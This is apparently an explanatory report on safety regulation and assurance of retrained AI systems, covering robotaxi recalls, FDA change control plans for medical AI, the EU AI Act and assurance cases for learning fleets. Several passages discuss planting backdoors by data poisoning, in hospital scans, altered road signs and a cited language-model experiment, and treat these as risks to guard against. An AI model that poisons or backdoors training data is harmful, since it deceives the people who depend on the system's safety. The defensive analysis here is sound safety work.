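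Retraining can also bring back a defect that an earlier version fixed. If the recall was completed with version 13 and the defect returns in version 14, the developer has to notice the regression and file again. The developer should therefore add the scenarios behind each recall to its permanent test set and run them on every later version.

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, so it does not depend entirely on manufacturers to identify defects. In 2026 it sought to renew this requirement for three years in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information, according to the NHTSA notice. The reports can start an investigation, but they do not cover flaws that have not yet led to a reportable crash.

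### The Waymo and Zoox recalls

Waymo had issued at least five recalls before it recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis in June 2026, and it issued two more in November. Each recall has its own NHTSA filing, so counting the filings is more reliable than counting from news reports, which sometimes treat several recalls as one.

| Recall | Cars | Flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the movement of a towed pickup truck | Update already installed |
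| June 2024 | 672 | Drove into a utility pole | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | On the entire fleet since December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Installed by 17 November |
| Spring 2026 | 3,791 | Could enter floodwater on fast roads | Immediate restriction, with a permanent remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | Over 3,800 | Entered freeway construction zones | Freeway restriction, then new software |
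| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes, and did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Cars kept off freeways because the freeway fix was not ready |

The first recall is a small example of a common-cause failure. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup at an unusual angle. A Waymo car incorrectly predicted the pickup's path and hit it, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup minutes later.

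The June 2026 recall came after Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in April and May, as described earlier. Waymo restricted freeway driving twice, and it began returning cars to freeways four days before every car had the new software.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has used recalls in a similar way. After one of its cars collided with another vehicle in Las Vegas in April 2025, Zoox paused its driverless service, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles. It recalled its fleet again in July 2026.

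### Fast correction or testing on the public

Supporters of the US system can point to how quickly these companies update every car. Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone updates each took less than two weeks to install, and its restriction on flooded roads took effect on the day of the incident that prompted it. Requiring approval for each change could have kept the dangerous version in service longer, unless the authority allowed emergency fixes or the company stopped the cars.

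A recall can be a public record of a repair already made, so its date can make the response look slower than it was. When Waymo recalled its cars in May 2025 for hitting chains and gates, the corrected software had been on the whole fleet for more than four months.

Besides the time from release to full installation, the delay includes the time a developer takes to recognise a problem and find a solution. NHTSA's investigation of the chain and gate collisions covered events going back to December 2022, almost two years before Waymo released the remedy. If recognising a problem or finding a solution takes two years, being able to install the update in two weeks offers little protection.

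Critics can also point out that the companies found the flaws involving the towed pickup, the utility pole, the school buses, the flooded road and the closed ramps through events on public roads. Other drivers, pedestrians and the children getting off the school buses had not agreed to take part in a test. In each case, the company's checks before release had failed to prevent the behaviour.

The filings do not show how many other flaws those checks caught. If a company found 99 dangerous flaws in simulation and missed one, only the missed flaw would lead to a recall. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of how well a company tests its software, and it also depends on how many miles the fleet drives and how readily the company reports defects. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is evidence that its cars have, on average, been no more dangerous to the public than human drivers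 would have been, though it cannot show that every version was safe.

Approval before sale would not necessarily have found these flaws either. Suppose a flaw appears in one of every 10,000 driving situations, and an authority tests a car in 200 situations chosen at random. The chance that the tests expose the flaw is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200 ≈ 2%

An authority can do better by choosing difficult situations, such as road works and school buses, but it must think of them first. An approval system offers more protection when it makes the developer justify its operational design domain and plan for failures in advance. For example, an authority could have asked for evidence about freeway closures before Waymo's cars first used freeways, or again before they returned in June 2026.

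The filings most clearly support a narrower criticism, that installing a remedy is not enough to show that it works. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars kept passing its stopped buses after the November 2025 update. The construction-zone problem also came back after every car had received the June software. In both cases, Waymo updated the fleet quickly but did not fully correct the behaviour.

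A regulator could ask the developer to state in each recall report how often the flaw occurred before the remedy, how often it should occur afterwards, and how many miles of driving are needed to test that claim. This would not require the regulator to approve every update. Suppose cars in the invented fleet entered closed lanes once per million freeway miles, and the developer claimed that new software had cut that rate to a tenth. The fleet would have to drive about 30 million freeway miles without entering a closed lane to support the claim with 95% confidence. Until then, the developer could return only some of the cars to freeways, or use safety drivers, and report the results before lifting the restriction for the rest.

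## Approving changes in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Road-vehicle authorities have not settled how large a change to a model must be before they review it again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers settle this in advance by describing, when they apply to sell a device, the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts this "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without applying again.

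### How the FDA's plans work

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another 510(k), so a manufacturer that retrained its model every quarter might have to file four a year.

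In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change needs no new application if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The current guidance on plans for AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's 2024 version:

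- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, the expected performance and how often updates will occur.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA does not appear to have revised this guidance in 2026. In September, Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) still cited the August 2025 version. A companion guidance for devices without AI was still a draft at that time, although the FDA had made finishing it a priority in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that, for fiscal 2027, the agency plans to finalise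 separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and to draft advice on generative AI.

Other countries may follow the same model. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from a forum of medical-device regulators, recommends the same three elements for medical software in general. It is not binding on any country, and not every regulator accepts such plans.

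### What a plan can and cannot change

The 2024 text lists three types of change that may be appropriate for a plan. The manufacturer can retrain the device on new data to improve its measured performance, extend it to new sources of the same kind of input (such as another make of scanner), or adapt it to a particular group within its approved patient population. The FDA wants only a few changes in a plan, each specific enough to test.

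A plan cannot change the device's intended use. One example in the guidance is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, with a plan that allows retraining to find more of them. The manufacturer uses the same images to train the software to detect collapsed lungs, which it does equally well. The manufacturer still needs a new application to sell that function because the plan did not include it.

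Approval covers the method as well as the change. In another example, a plan allows retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new application, even though the plan lists the change.

A manufacturer that cannot resolve a version's test failure must record the failure and not release the version. Releasing a significant change outside the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

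Two rules guard against a slow decline over many updates. The manufacturer must compare each version with both the original and the previous one. A company that bases a 510(k) on someone else's device must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, rather than one changed later under a plan.

### A plan for 200 hospitals

Suppose a program checks CT scans of the head for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's queue. Two hundred hospitals use it. Each takes 500 head scans a month, and 5% of them show a bleed. The original version finds 93% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the other scans (its specificity). Each quarter, the manufacturer retrains the model on the 300,000 new scans from these hospitals. A plan for this program could contain the following terms.

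| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain the existing model, reset its alert threshold, and accept more CT scanners that meet a stated image standard |
| Changes that need a new application | Use on children, detection of other conditions, or clearing scans without a radiologist |
| Test data | Each quarter, 2,000 new scans with bleeds and 6,000 without, from 60 other hospitals. No patient is in both the training and test data, and the developers have no access to the test scans |
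| Right answers for the test | Three radiologists read each scan without seeing the program's output |
| Minimum sensitivity overall | Find 1,823 of 2,000 bleeds, for 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 90% |
| Minimum sensitivity per group | Find 179 of 200 bleeds in each of ten groups (men and women in five age bands), for 95% confidence that it is above 85% |
| Minimum specificity | Clear 5,322 of 6,000 scans without bleeds, for 95% confidence that it is above 88% |
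| Comparison with earlier versions | Sensitivity at most 2 percentage points below the original and the previous version on the same scans |
| Condition for blocking a release | Failure of any of these tests |
| First stage of release | 20 hospitals for two weeks |
| Condition for stopping | If the program misses 26 or more bleeds in the first stage, all 20 hospitals return to the previous version |

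The first stage covers about 5,000 scans, of which 250 show bleeds. A version as good as the original would miss 17 or 18 of these bleeds on average and would reach the limit of 26 about 3% of the time. A version with 88% sensitivity would miss 30 on average and reach the limit about 81% of the time.

The group tests are less reliable because each includes only 200 bleeds. If sensitivity in one group fell from 93% to 88%, the new version would pass that group's test about 30% of the time. A version with 93% sensitivity in every group would fail at least one of the ten tests by chance in about 22% of quarters. Testing 500 bleeds per group would almost eliminate these false failures, but it would require 5,000 bleeds a quarter, and the 60 test hospitals see only about 4,500.

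### Which failures the plan would catch

| Risk | Would the plan catch it? |
|---|---|
| Bad data that makes the model worse in general | Yes, if the loss is large enough to show in the tests |
| A large loss in one of the ten groups | Usually |
| A loss in a small group that the plan does not list, such as patients with a rare implant | Probably not |
| Old cases that the new version gets wrong | Only if they outnumber the gains by enough to fail a test |
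| A backdoor | Not unless the test scans contain the trigger |
| Wrong training labels that follow the model's own mistakes | Only if they lower the score on independently labelled scans |

The guidance addresses poisoning by suggesting that manufacturers explain what prevents "malicious addition or deletion of data" and how they will trace problems in the data. These controls make an attack harder, but the guidance does not prescribe a test for backdoors. In the example, one hospital supplies 1,500 training scans a quarter. Nobody has established how many poisoned scans it takes to plant a backdoor, but if 250 were enough, as 250 documents were in the experiments on language models, a single compromised hospital could supply them all.

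The plan could also miss a regression. A version that finds 60 bleeds the old one missed, but misses 50 that the old one found, would pass if the losses were not concentrated in one group. The manufacturer could guard against this by adding a limit on the negative flip rate.

The training labels are another weakness, because they come from radiologists who have seen the program's output. Suppose radiologists find every bleed that the program flags but only 70% of those it misses. Out of 2,000 bleeds, the program misses 140, and the radiologists record 42 of those scans as clear. The program's sensitivity would then appear to be 95% instead of 93% when measured against their reports, and retraining would teach it that those 42 scans are normal. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether errors in the reference answers correlate with the model's errors. Independent readers solve the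 problem for the 8,000 test scans, but having three of them read 300,000 training scans a quarter would be very expensive.

### Models that adapt automatically or differ between sites

The FDA is willing to consider plans for models that update automatically ("continuous learning"). It warns that these plans are more complex, suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can change, and recommends discussing the plans with the agency before applying. This is more permissive than EASA's proposed aviation rules, which exclude learning in operation. In practice, manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after sale.

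A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the labelling should describe the version each site uses. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies.

Local versions are much harder to test. Each hospital in the example sees about 75 bleeds a quarter. A hospital could show with 95% confidence that its own version's sensitivity was above 90% only if that version missed at most two of them. A version with a true sensitivity of 93% would miss so few only about 10% of the time. The manufacturer could combine results from many hospitals, but would then have to justify assuming that the local versions perform alike.

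### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The researchers also checked what manufacturers and the FDA had disclosed about each plan.

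| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Protocol for making and testing them | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

The plan that the FDA reviewed may include elements missing from the public record. But for one plan in ten, a hospital could not find out from that record which changes to expect. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used revised labelling or instructions to notify users, and only 33% used a notice in the software itself, where users would be more likely to see it.

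Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. Use may be low partly because manufacturers that do not intend to retrain their models have little reason to prepare a plan.

The retraining of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, is an example of an authorised change. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The manufacturer ensured that no patient's data appeared in more than one data set, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in any subgroup it tested.

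Oversight after release is weaker. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because such a decline is not a reportable event. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform in use. A manufacturer's own monitoring is therefore an important part of any plan.

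### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also exempts planned changes from a new assessment, but gives less detail about how to plan them. The provider of a high-risk AI system must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

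Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. That documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements.

The hospital program is a learned system because each version stays fixed until the next release, so the special provision may not apply to it. The general definition would probably lead to the same result, because the manufacturer planned the quarterly retraining from the start.

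For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outsider has to examine the planned changes. A provider could therefore set lenient pass marks and approve its own plan. Many medical devices, however, must be assessed by an independent body under EU device law, so their approval is closer to the US system.

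Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops), and to take measures against any loops that remain. The mislabelled scans in the hospital example are the same kind of problem. But on a narrow reading, the duty would not cover a fixed model that the manufacturer retrains between releases. Article 15(5) requires measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components "where appropriate", but sets no test for them.

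None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 if they have the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 if they are in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, so Article 43(4), the provision on planned changes, does not apply to them. EU authorities must take the Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, into account when they write new rules under those laws, but those requirements do not include Article 43(4). A pre-approved change plan for vehicles or aircraft would need its own legal basis.

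### The case for using such plans in vehicles and aircraft

A plan would let a developer release frequent updates without asking an authority to judge each one. The invented car fleet retrains its model about nine times a year. An authority could approve the permitted changes and pass marks once, then concentrate on changes outside the plan, such as driving in snow or in a new country. Safety fixes within the plan could also reach the cars sooner.

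Fixing the pass marks in advance also makes it harder to override a warning the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer with an approved plan could not let good user ratings outweigh testers' doubts unless the plan allowed it. Such a plan also has an advantage over the Dutch proposal to audit a car maker's AI management system, because it adds tests that each new version has to pass.

Aviation already has some of what it needs to approve changes in advance, including EASA's emphasis on controlled, documented changes. Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser would be a reasonable first candidate for a change plan, since it is low-risk and only advises the pilot.

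### The case against

The strength of a plan depends on the tests the developer can run before release. In the hospital example, 2,000 scans with bleeds are enough to show that sensitivity is above 90%. A new driving model would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that it matches the human record, and no practical test could confirm the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft. For driving and aircraft, the pass marks would have to use substitutes, such as simulated crashes, and an authority would have to accept in advance that these predict real harm for every future version.

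Hospitals also have better outcome data. A recorded scan is a fair test for any later version of the program, because its answer does not alter the image and a panel of radiologists can establish the right answer. A recorded drive is a weaker test, because other road users react to the car and the safest manoeuvre is often unclear.

In the example, a radiologist reads every scan, so a bleed the program misses is usually diagnosed late rather than never, though this protection weakens if radiologists come to rely on the program. A driverless car has no one on board to catch a mistake within seconds. A flawed update could cause many crashes on the same day if all 4,000 cars encountered the conditions that trigger the fault, and a failure on one airliner could endanger several hundred people. The hospital program could also fail at many sites at once, but radiologists could go back to reading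 scans in the order they arrived.

These differences are a reason to start with narrow plans. An authority could allow a car developer to retrain its perception model for roads and weather already in the operational design domain, if each version passed a fixed set of simulated scenarios and a staged release with limits set in advance. The authority would still review any change to the operational design domain, the run-time monitor or the pass marks.

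## What an assurance case for a learning fleet can claim

A developer has to give the authority reasons to believe that the next version will be safe, whether the authority reviews every version or accepts a change plan in advance. An assurance case sets out those reasons in a form that others can check. A developer that updates its fleet every few weeks cannot easily write the case from scratch each time, so it needs to know which parts of the old case still hold after retraining.

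### How a case is built

A case starts from a top claim, such as "version 13 is acceptably safe as a driverless taxi in Phoenix". No single test can establish that, so the developer divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. One branch for the invented fleet might look like this:

- Claim: the car stops at stop signs.
  - Claim: the model detects each sign early enough. Evidence: test results on 3,000 recorded signs.
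  - Claim: the brakes can stop the car in the distance that remains. Evidence: track tests on wet and dry roads.
  - Assumption: the car approaches stop signs at no more than 40 mph.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these parts. In this example, it is that a car will stop if it detects the sign in time and has good enough brakes, assuming it is not going too fast. If the developer later raises the speed limit in the software, the assumption about speed fails, and both test results may still be correct but no longer enough to show that the car will stop.

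Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model cases for the British defence laboratory Dstl, also record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the car driving past a stop sign. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, such as the discovery that the test signs were also in the training data. Retraining mostly produces undercutting defeaters. Once version 14 replaces version 13, the test results for version 13 no longer show that the deployed system is safe, though they give no reason to think it is dangerous.

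### What retraining does to an AMLAS case

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages with the example of a road-sign detector. Each stage produces evidence and has a template argument for engineers to fill in.

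The engineers first work out what the car needs from the detector. In the example, the detector must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres, place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. The engineers then restate these needs in machine-learning terms. In the example, the detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Mean average precision is a score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections.

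The next table gives the main claim of each stage and the likely effect of retraining the model on new fleet data.

| Stage | Main claim | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment | The requirements stand if the car and its operational design domain stay the same, but the component has to be shown to meet them again |
| Requirements | The machine-learning requirements capture those safety requirements | Stands, unless service has revealed a new hazard |
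| Data | The data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Needs new evidence, because the data has changed |
| Learning | The type of model, its parameters and the training process are suitable | The choice of model type may stand, but the internal test results lapse |
| Verification | The model meets each requirement on independent data | Lapses for every requirement |
| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements once installed | Hardware checks stand, but integration tests need repeating |

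The parts of the assurance case that remain valid after a model update mostly describe the car and its surroundings, while those that no longer hold describe the model. The test data can also become weaker evidence. Paterson and colleagues require verification to be independent of development, and that independence weakens if engineers study one version's test failures to train the next.

Repeating the same measurement after retraining may not be enough. A detector that detects each sign in 95% of its frames could have the same average score as one that misses one sign in twenty in every frame. Retraining could turn the first into the second without changing the score, so the developer should also count the signs that the detector never detects.

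Deployment can reopen even the scope stage. When doctors began using an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had missed, in which the system correctly detects cancer but marks too little of the tissue.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that advises on sepsis treatment, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and a satellite-based wildfire alert system. These studies show that engineers can build an assurance case for a real component. Paterson and colleagues do not report a study that followed a case through successive retrained versions, and they list assurance throughout a system's life as future work.

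### Two ways to reuse an old case

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping some parts of an AMLAS case fixed while engineers reassess the rest. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which a developer freezes some layers of a neural network and retrains the others.

The process has three stages. During initial development, engineers build the case and review its assumptions to decide what to monitor. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, they need a monitor that detects children's voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to improve the model, people assess which claims the change affects. They may decide to restrict where the system operates instead of retraining it. If they retrain it, they choose a method that limits how much of the case they must redo, then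 repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

Picardi and colleagues illustrated the process with examples but did not test it on a working system. They also acknowledged that they did not yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model that learns incrementally, which is the problem a fleet developer most needs to solve. Freezing some layers is not enough, because the retrained layers can use the frozen layers' output differently and so change any decision. A developer can more safely reuse evidence about things outside the model, such as the labelling of old data still in the training set.

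In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) try to partly automate the search for affected claims. They turn each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula and attach tags such as "braking distance" or "detection". When something changes, engineers search for the relevant tags, and software checks whether each condition still holds.

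In one example, a driverless factory vehicle brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The assurance case claims that braking for a non-existent obstacle is inconvenient but safe, because any vehicle behind keeps enough distance to stop. If vehicles travel at 1 metre per second, brake at 1 metre per second squared and stay at least 1 metre apart, the vehicle behind needs v²/(2a), or 0.5 metres, to stop. If the factory doubles the speed, that vehicle needs 2 metres, so a 1-metre gap is no longer enough and the assurance case software highlights the evidence in red.

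Cheng and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If every condition still holds, engineers only need to update the stored values, though they may need to repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. If a condition fails, they can collect more data or improve the system until the condition holds again. If the change alters the kinds of error the system can make, they may have to rewrite the argument.

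The paper describes a prototype that displays the case and connects it to a database and a testing tool, but reports no measurements of how much work it saved or how many effects it missed. The method suits changes to a known quantity, such as speed. After retraining, a search for "detection" would return almost every claim about the model, and each would need a new measurement. The method would then help by listing the required tests automatically, but it would not reduce their number.

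*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a related method, ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a case that an update affects and uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first. For a fleet, the order should also depend on how much harm would follow if the claim that the evidence supports were false.

### Indicators that test a case in service

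A case can also fail without an update, because the roads change or because an assumption was wrong from the start. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore requires safety performance indicators, each of which compares a measurement with a threshold for a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to respond.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains the two types of safety performance indicator in UL 4600. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, are meant to give warning. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

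Two of its rules are especially relevant to retraining. The developer must link indicator data to the configuration that produced it, so that a good record for version 13 does not hide a bad start for version 14. When assessing the safety impact of an update, the developer must also consider whether the indicators need to change. For example, a threshold based on the model's confidence could lose its meaning if the new version is generally more confident.

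A claim can be false even if its indicator stays within the threshold. Ratiu and colleagues list this among eleven challenges to any argument based on indicators, along with the possibility that a warning comes too late or that nobody finds the cause in time. They propose "meta-indicators" to test the indicators, such as a count of losses that occurred without any warning from the lower levels of the case. If the invented fleet had five injury crashes without a warning from any leading indicator, the developer would need better indicators as well as a better model.

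*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that a developer should never leave an invalid assurance case in place after deployment. For a fleet, the developer therefore needs a restriction it can impose at once, such as keeping cars off freeways, because releasing a new version will take longer.

### Cases that update continuously

Recent work goes further by changing the confidence in a claim as data arrives. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour and s against, these are

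belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In one example, a model that detects traffic cones found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%, a disbelief of 4.3% and an uncertainty of 0.1%. The uncertainty was then increased because the test data might be imperfect.

In operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts against the claim if the model misses at least half of the cones within range. Adding ten frames with three violations to the original count would lower belief in the claim only from 95.6% to 95.5%. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that immediately moves belief to disbelief, while good frames raise belief slowly.

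The demonstration used a driving simulator, which supplied the true position of every cone. For a real car, the developer would have to get these positions from another sensor or by labeling the recordings later. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, but a car that misses a cone in one group will often miss it in the next. Because of the penalty, the result is a warning signal and not a probability that the car is safe.

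*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template whose top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The template supports this claim with a verified procedure for making changes, no statistically significant decline on safety tests, indicators within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the new safety case.

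The requirement about statistical significance is too weak. Suppose the old version fails 4 of 200 scenarios and the new one fails 10 of another 200. The failure rate is two and a half times as high, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the new version could still pass. A small test would therefore make approval easier. The developer should instead have to show that any decline is smaller than a margin set in advance, as Lee and colleagues require in a different template. Their case study applied that template to an AI system for scoring government tenders, so it did not test the template for updates.

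The wider evidence is also thin. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms for monitoring, documenting and controlling machine-learning systems in use. Many studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic production settings. The mechanisms usually covered isolated parts of the process and rarely connected live monitoring to the record of how a model was made and who was responsible for it.

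### Four designs compared

A developer can build the case for a learning fleet around four different top claims.

| Design | Top claim | Main evidence | Weakest assumption | Pace of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh case | This version is acceptably safe | New tests of this version, with reused evidence about the car and its surroundings | The tests represent the conditions the fleet will meet | Weeks or months for a car |
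| Agreed plan | Any version that stays within the plan and passes its tests is acceptably safe | The plan, and each version's test results | The tests predict real harm for every future version | As often as versions pass |
| Fixed monitor | The fixed parts prevent certain accidents whatever the model does | Proofs and tests of the monitor and safe controller | The model and monitor do not fail together | Days, for the accidents covered |
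| Learning process | The process produces only acceptably safe models | Audits of the process, and the record of earlier changes | Future changes will resemble past ones | Continuous |

A developer can currently support a new assurance case covering harm that is frequent enough to measure. In the hypothetical fleet, that includes injury crashes, if simulation provides the first evidence and a staged release provides the rest. No version stays on the road long enough to provide direct evidence about deaths, so the case for those has to rely on less severe crashes and on comparison with earlier versions. This approach cannot support a case for a component whose failure could kill hundreds of people.

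An agreed plan can be justified now where tests measure the relevant harm directly and a person can catch errors, as with the program that sorts head scans. For driverless cars, the plan could cover narrow changes whose likely failures are minor collisions or needless stops, but not yet changes that could cause deaths.

The case for a fixed monitor can cover deaths, but only in the accidents the monitor was built to prevent. It provides no evidence about a hundred cars that stop safely but block an ambulance. It also depends on any data from the model keeping the meaning the monitor expects. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down the assumptions at each such connection and revising them along with the model and its training data. If a retrained model reports distances from the camera instead of the front bumper, every obstacle seems further away than it is, and a correct monitor can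 brake too late.

Because a learning system changes without a release, only an assurance case for the learning process itself would suit it. At present, such a case can be supported only where the worst result is a nuisance that the user can see and undo, such as a poor word suggestion on a phone. A code suggestion can do more harm, because it may contain a security flaw that the programmer fails to notice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that robots that adapt in the field may improve while weakening limits that engineers had already validated.

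For the invented fleet, the most defensible approach now is to write a new assurance case for each version and use a fixed monitor for the accidents it can prevent. The developer can reuse the evidence for the monitor and spend the time before each release testing what the monitor does not cover.

### A case for the fleet's next update

Suppose the developer wants to replace version 13 with version 14, which it has retrained to recognise closed freeway ramps. The cars, the run-time monitor and the operational design domain stay the same. The assurance case's top claim is that the replacement adds no unacceptable risk. This is narrower than the claim that version 14 is safe, and it depends on an existing case for version 13.

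| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Every new training clip came from a known car, and no car supplied more than 50 in a month | Signatures and counts, checked by staff outside the training team | Honest cars filmed and signed a road sign that a bystander had altered |
| Regression | Version 14 fails at most 0.1% of the safety-critical scenarios that version 13 passed | No failures in 3,000 of these scenarios, chosen at random and run in a closed-loop simulator | The developer tried many candidates and kept the one that passed |
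| Common-cause failure | A power cut affecting 800 cars will not overload remote assistance | Version 14's rate of requests at dark traffic lights, compared with the operators' capacity | Another shared trigger, which nobody listed, causes a similar overload |
| Staged release | A flaw that appears at least once per 100,000 miles will probably show before more than 400 cars have the update | Two days with 40 cars, then five days with 400 | The trial cars never met the conditions that expose the flaw |
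| Reversal | Every car can return to version 13 or stay parked within two hours | A successful rehearsal on 40 cars | Version 13 cannot read maps issued since the rehearsal |

A limit of 20 clips per location would partly answer the defeater about data origin. If a backdoor needed 250 clips, the bystander would have to alter at least 13 signs instead of one. The 250 figure is an assumption, so the developer should record the defeater as reduced rather than removed.

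Passing all 3,000 scenarios in the regression test puts the 95% upper limit on a candidate's failure rate at 0.1%, but this evidence is weaker if the developer tests many candidates. A candidate with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing, so if the developer tries 20 such candidates, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer should choose the candidate with other tests, run the 3,000 scenarios once, and use new scenarios for the next update. It also needs to check the simulator against real driving, particularly if the simulator and the driving model share an origin.

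For the power cut, suppose each of the 800 cars reaches six dark junctions an hour, or 4,800 in all. Ten operators can answer 600 requests an hour, and the rest of the fleet needs about 130 of those answers. The 800 cars can therefore request help at no more than about 10% of dark junctions. If cars running version 13 request help at 5%, they make 240 requests an hour and the operators can cope. If retraining has made version 14 more cautious and its cars request help at 12%, they make 576, and the backlog grows by more than 100 every hour. Cheng and colleagues' method works well here because the software can compare the measured rate with the limit for every new version.

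No list of triggers will be complete. The developer can limit the damage from an unlisted trigger by requiring cars to leave the traffic lane without remote help and by capping the number of cars in each district.

The two trial stages cover 312,000 miles, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears once per 104,000 miles. If the trial takes place in dry weather, the developer can keep version 13 in wet cities until version 14 has driven in rain. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a phased release puts several versions on the road together, and that the developer has to show they interact safely. A version 13 car and a version 14 car could each wait for the other at a narrow junction, so the simulation should include both versions together.

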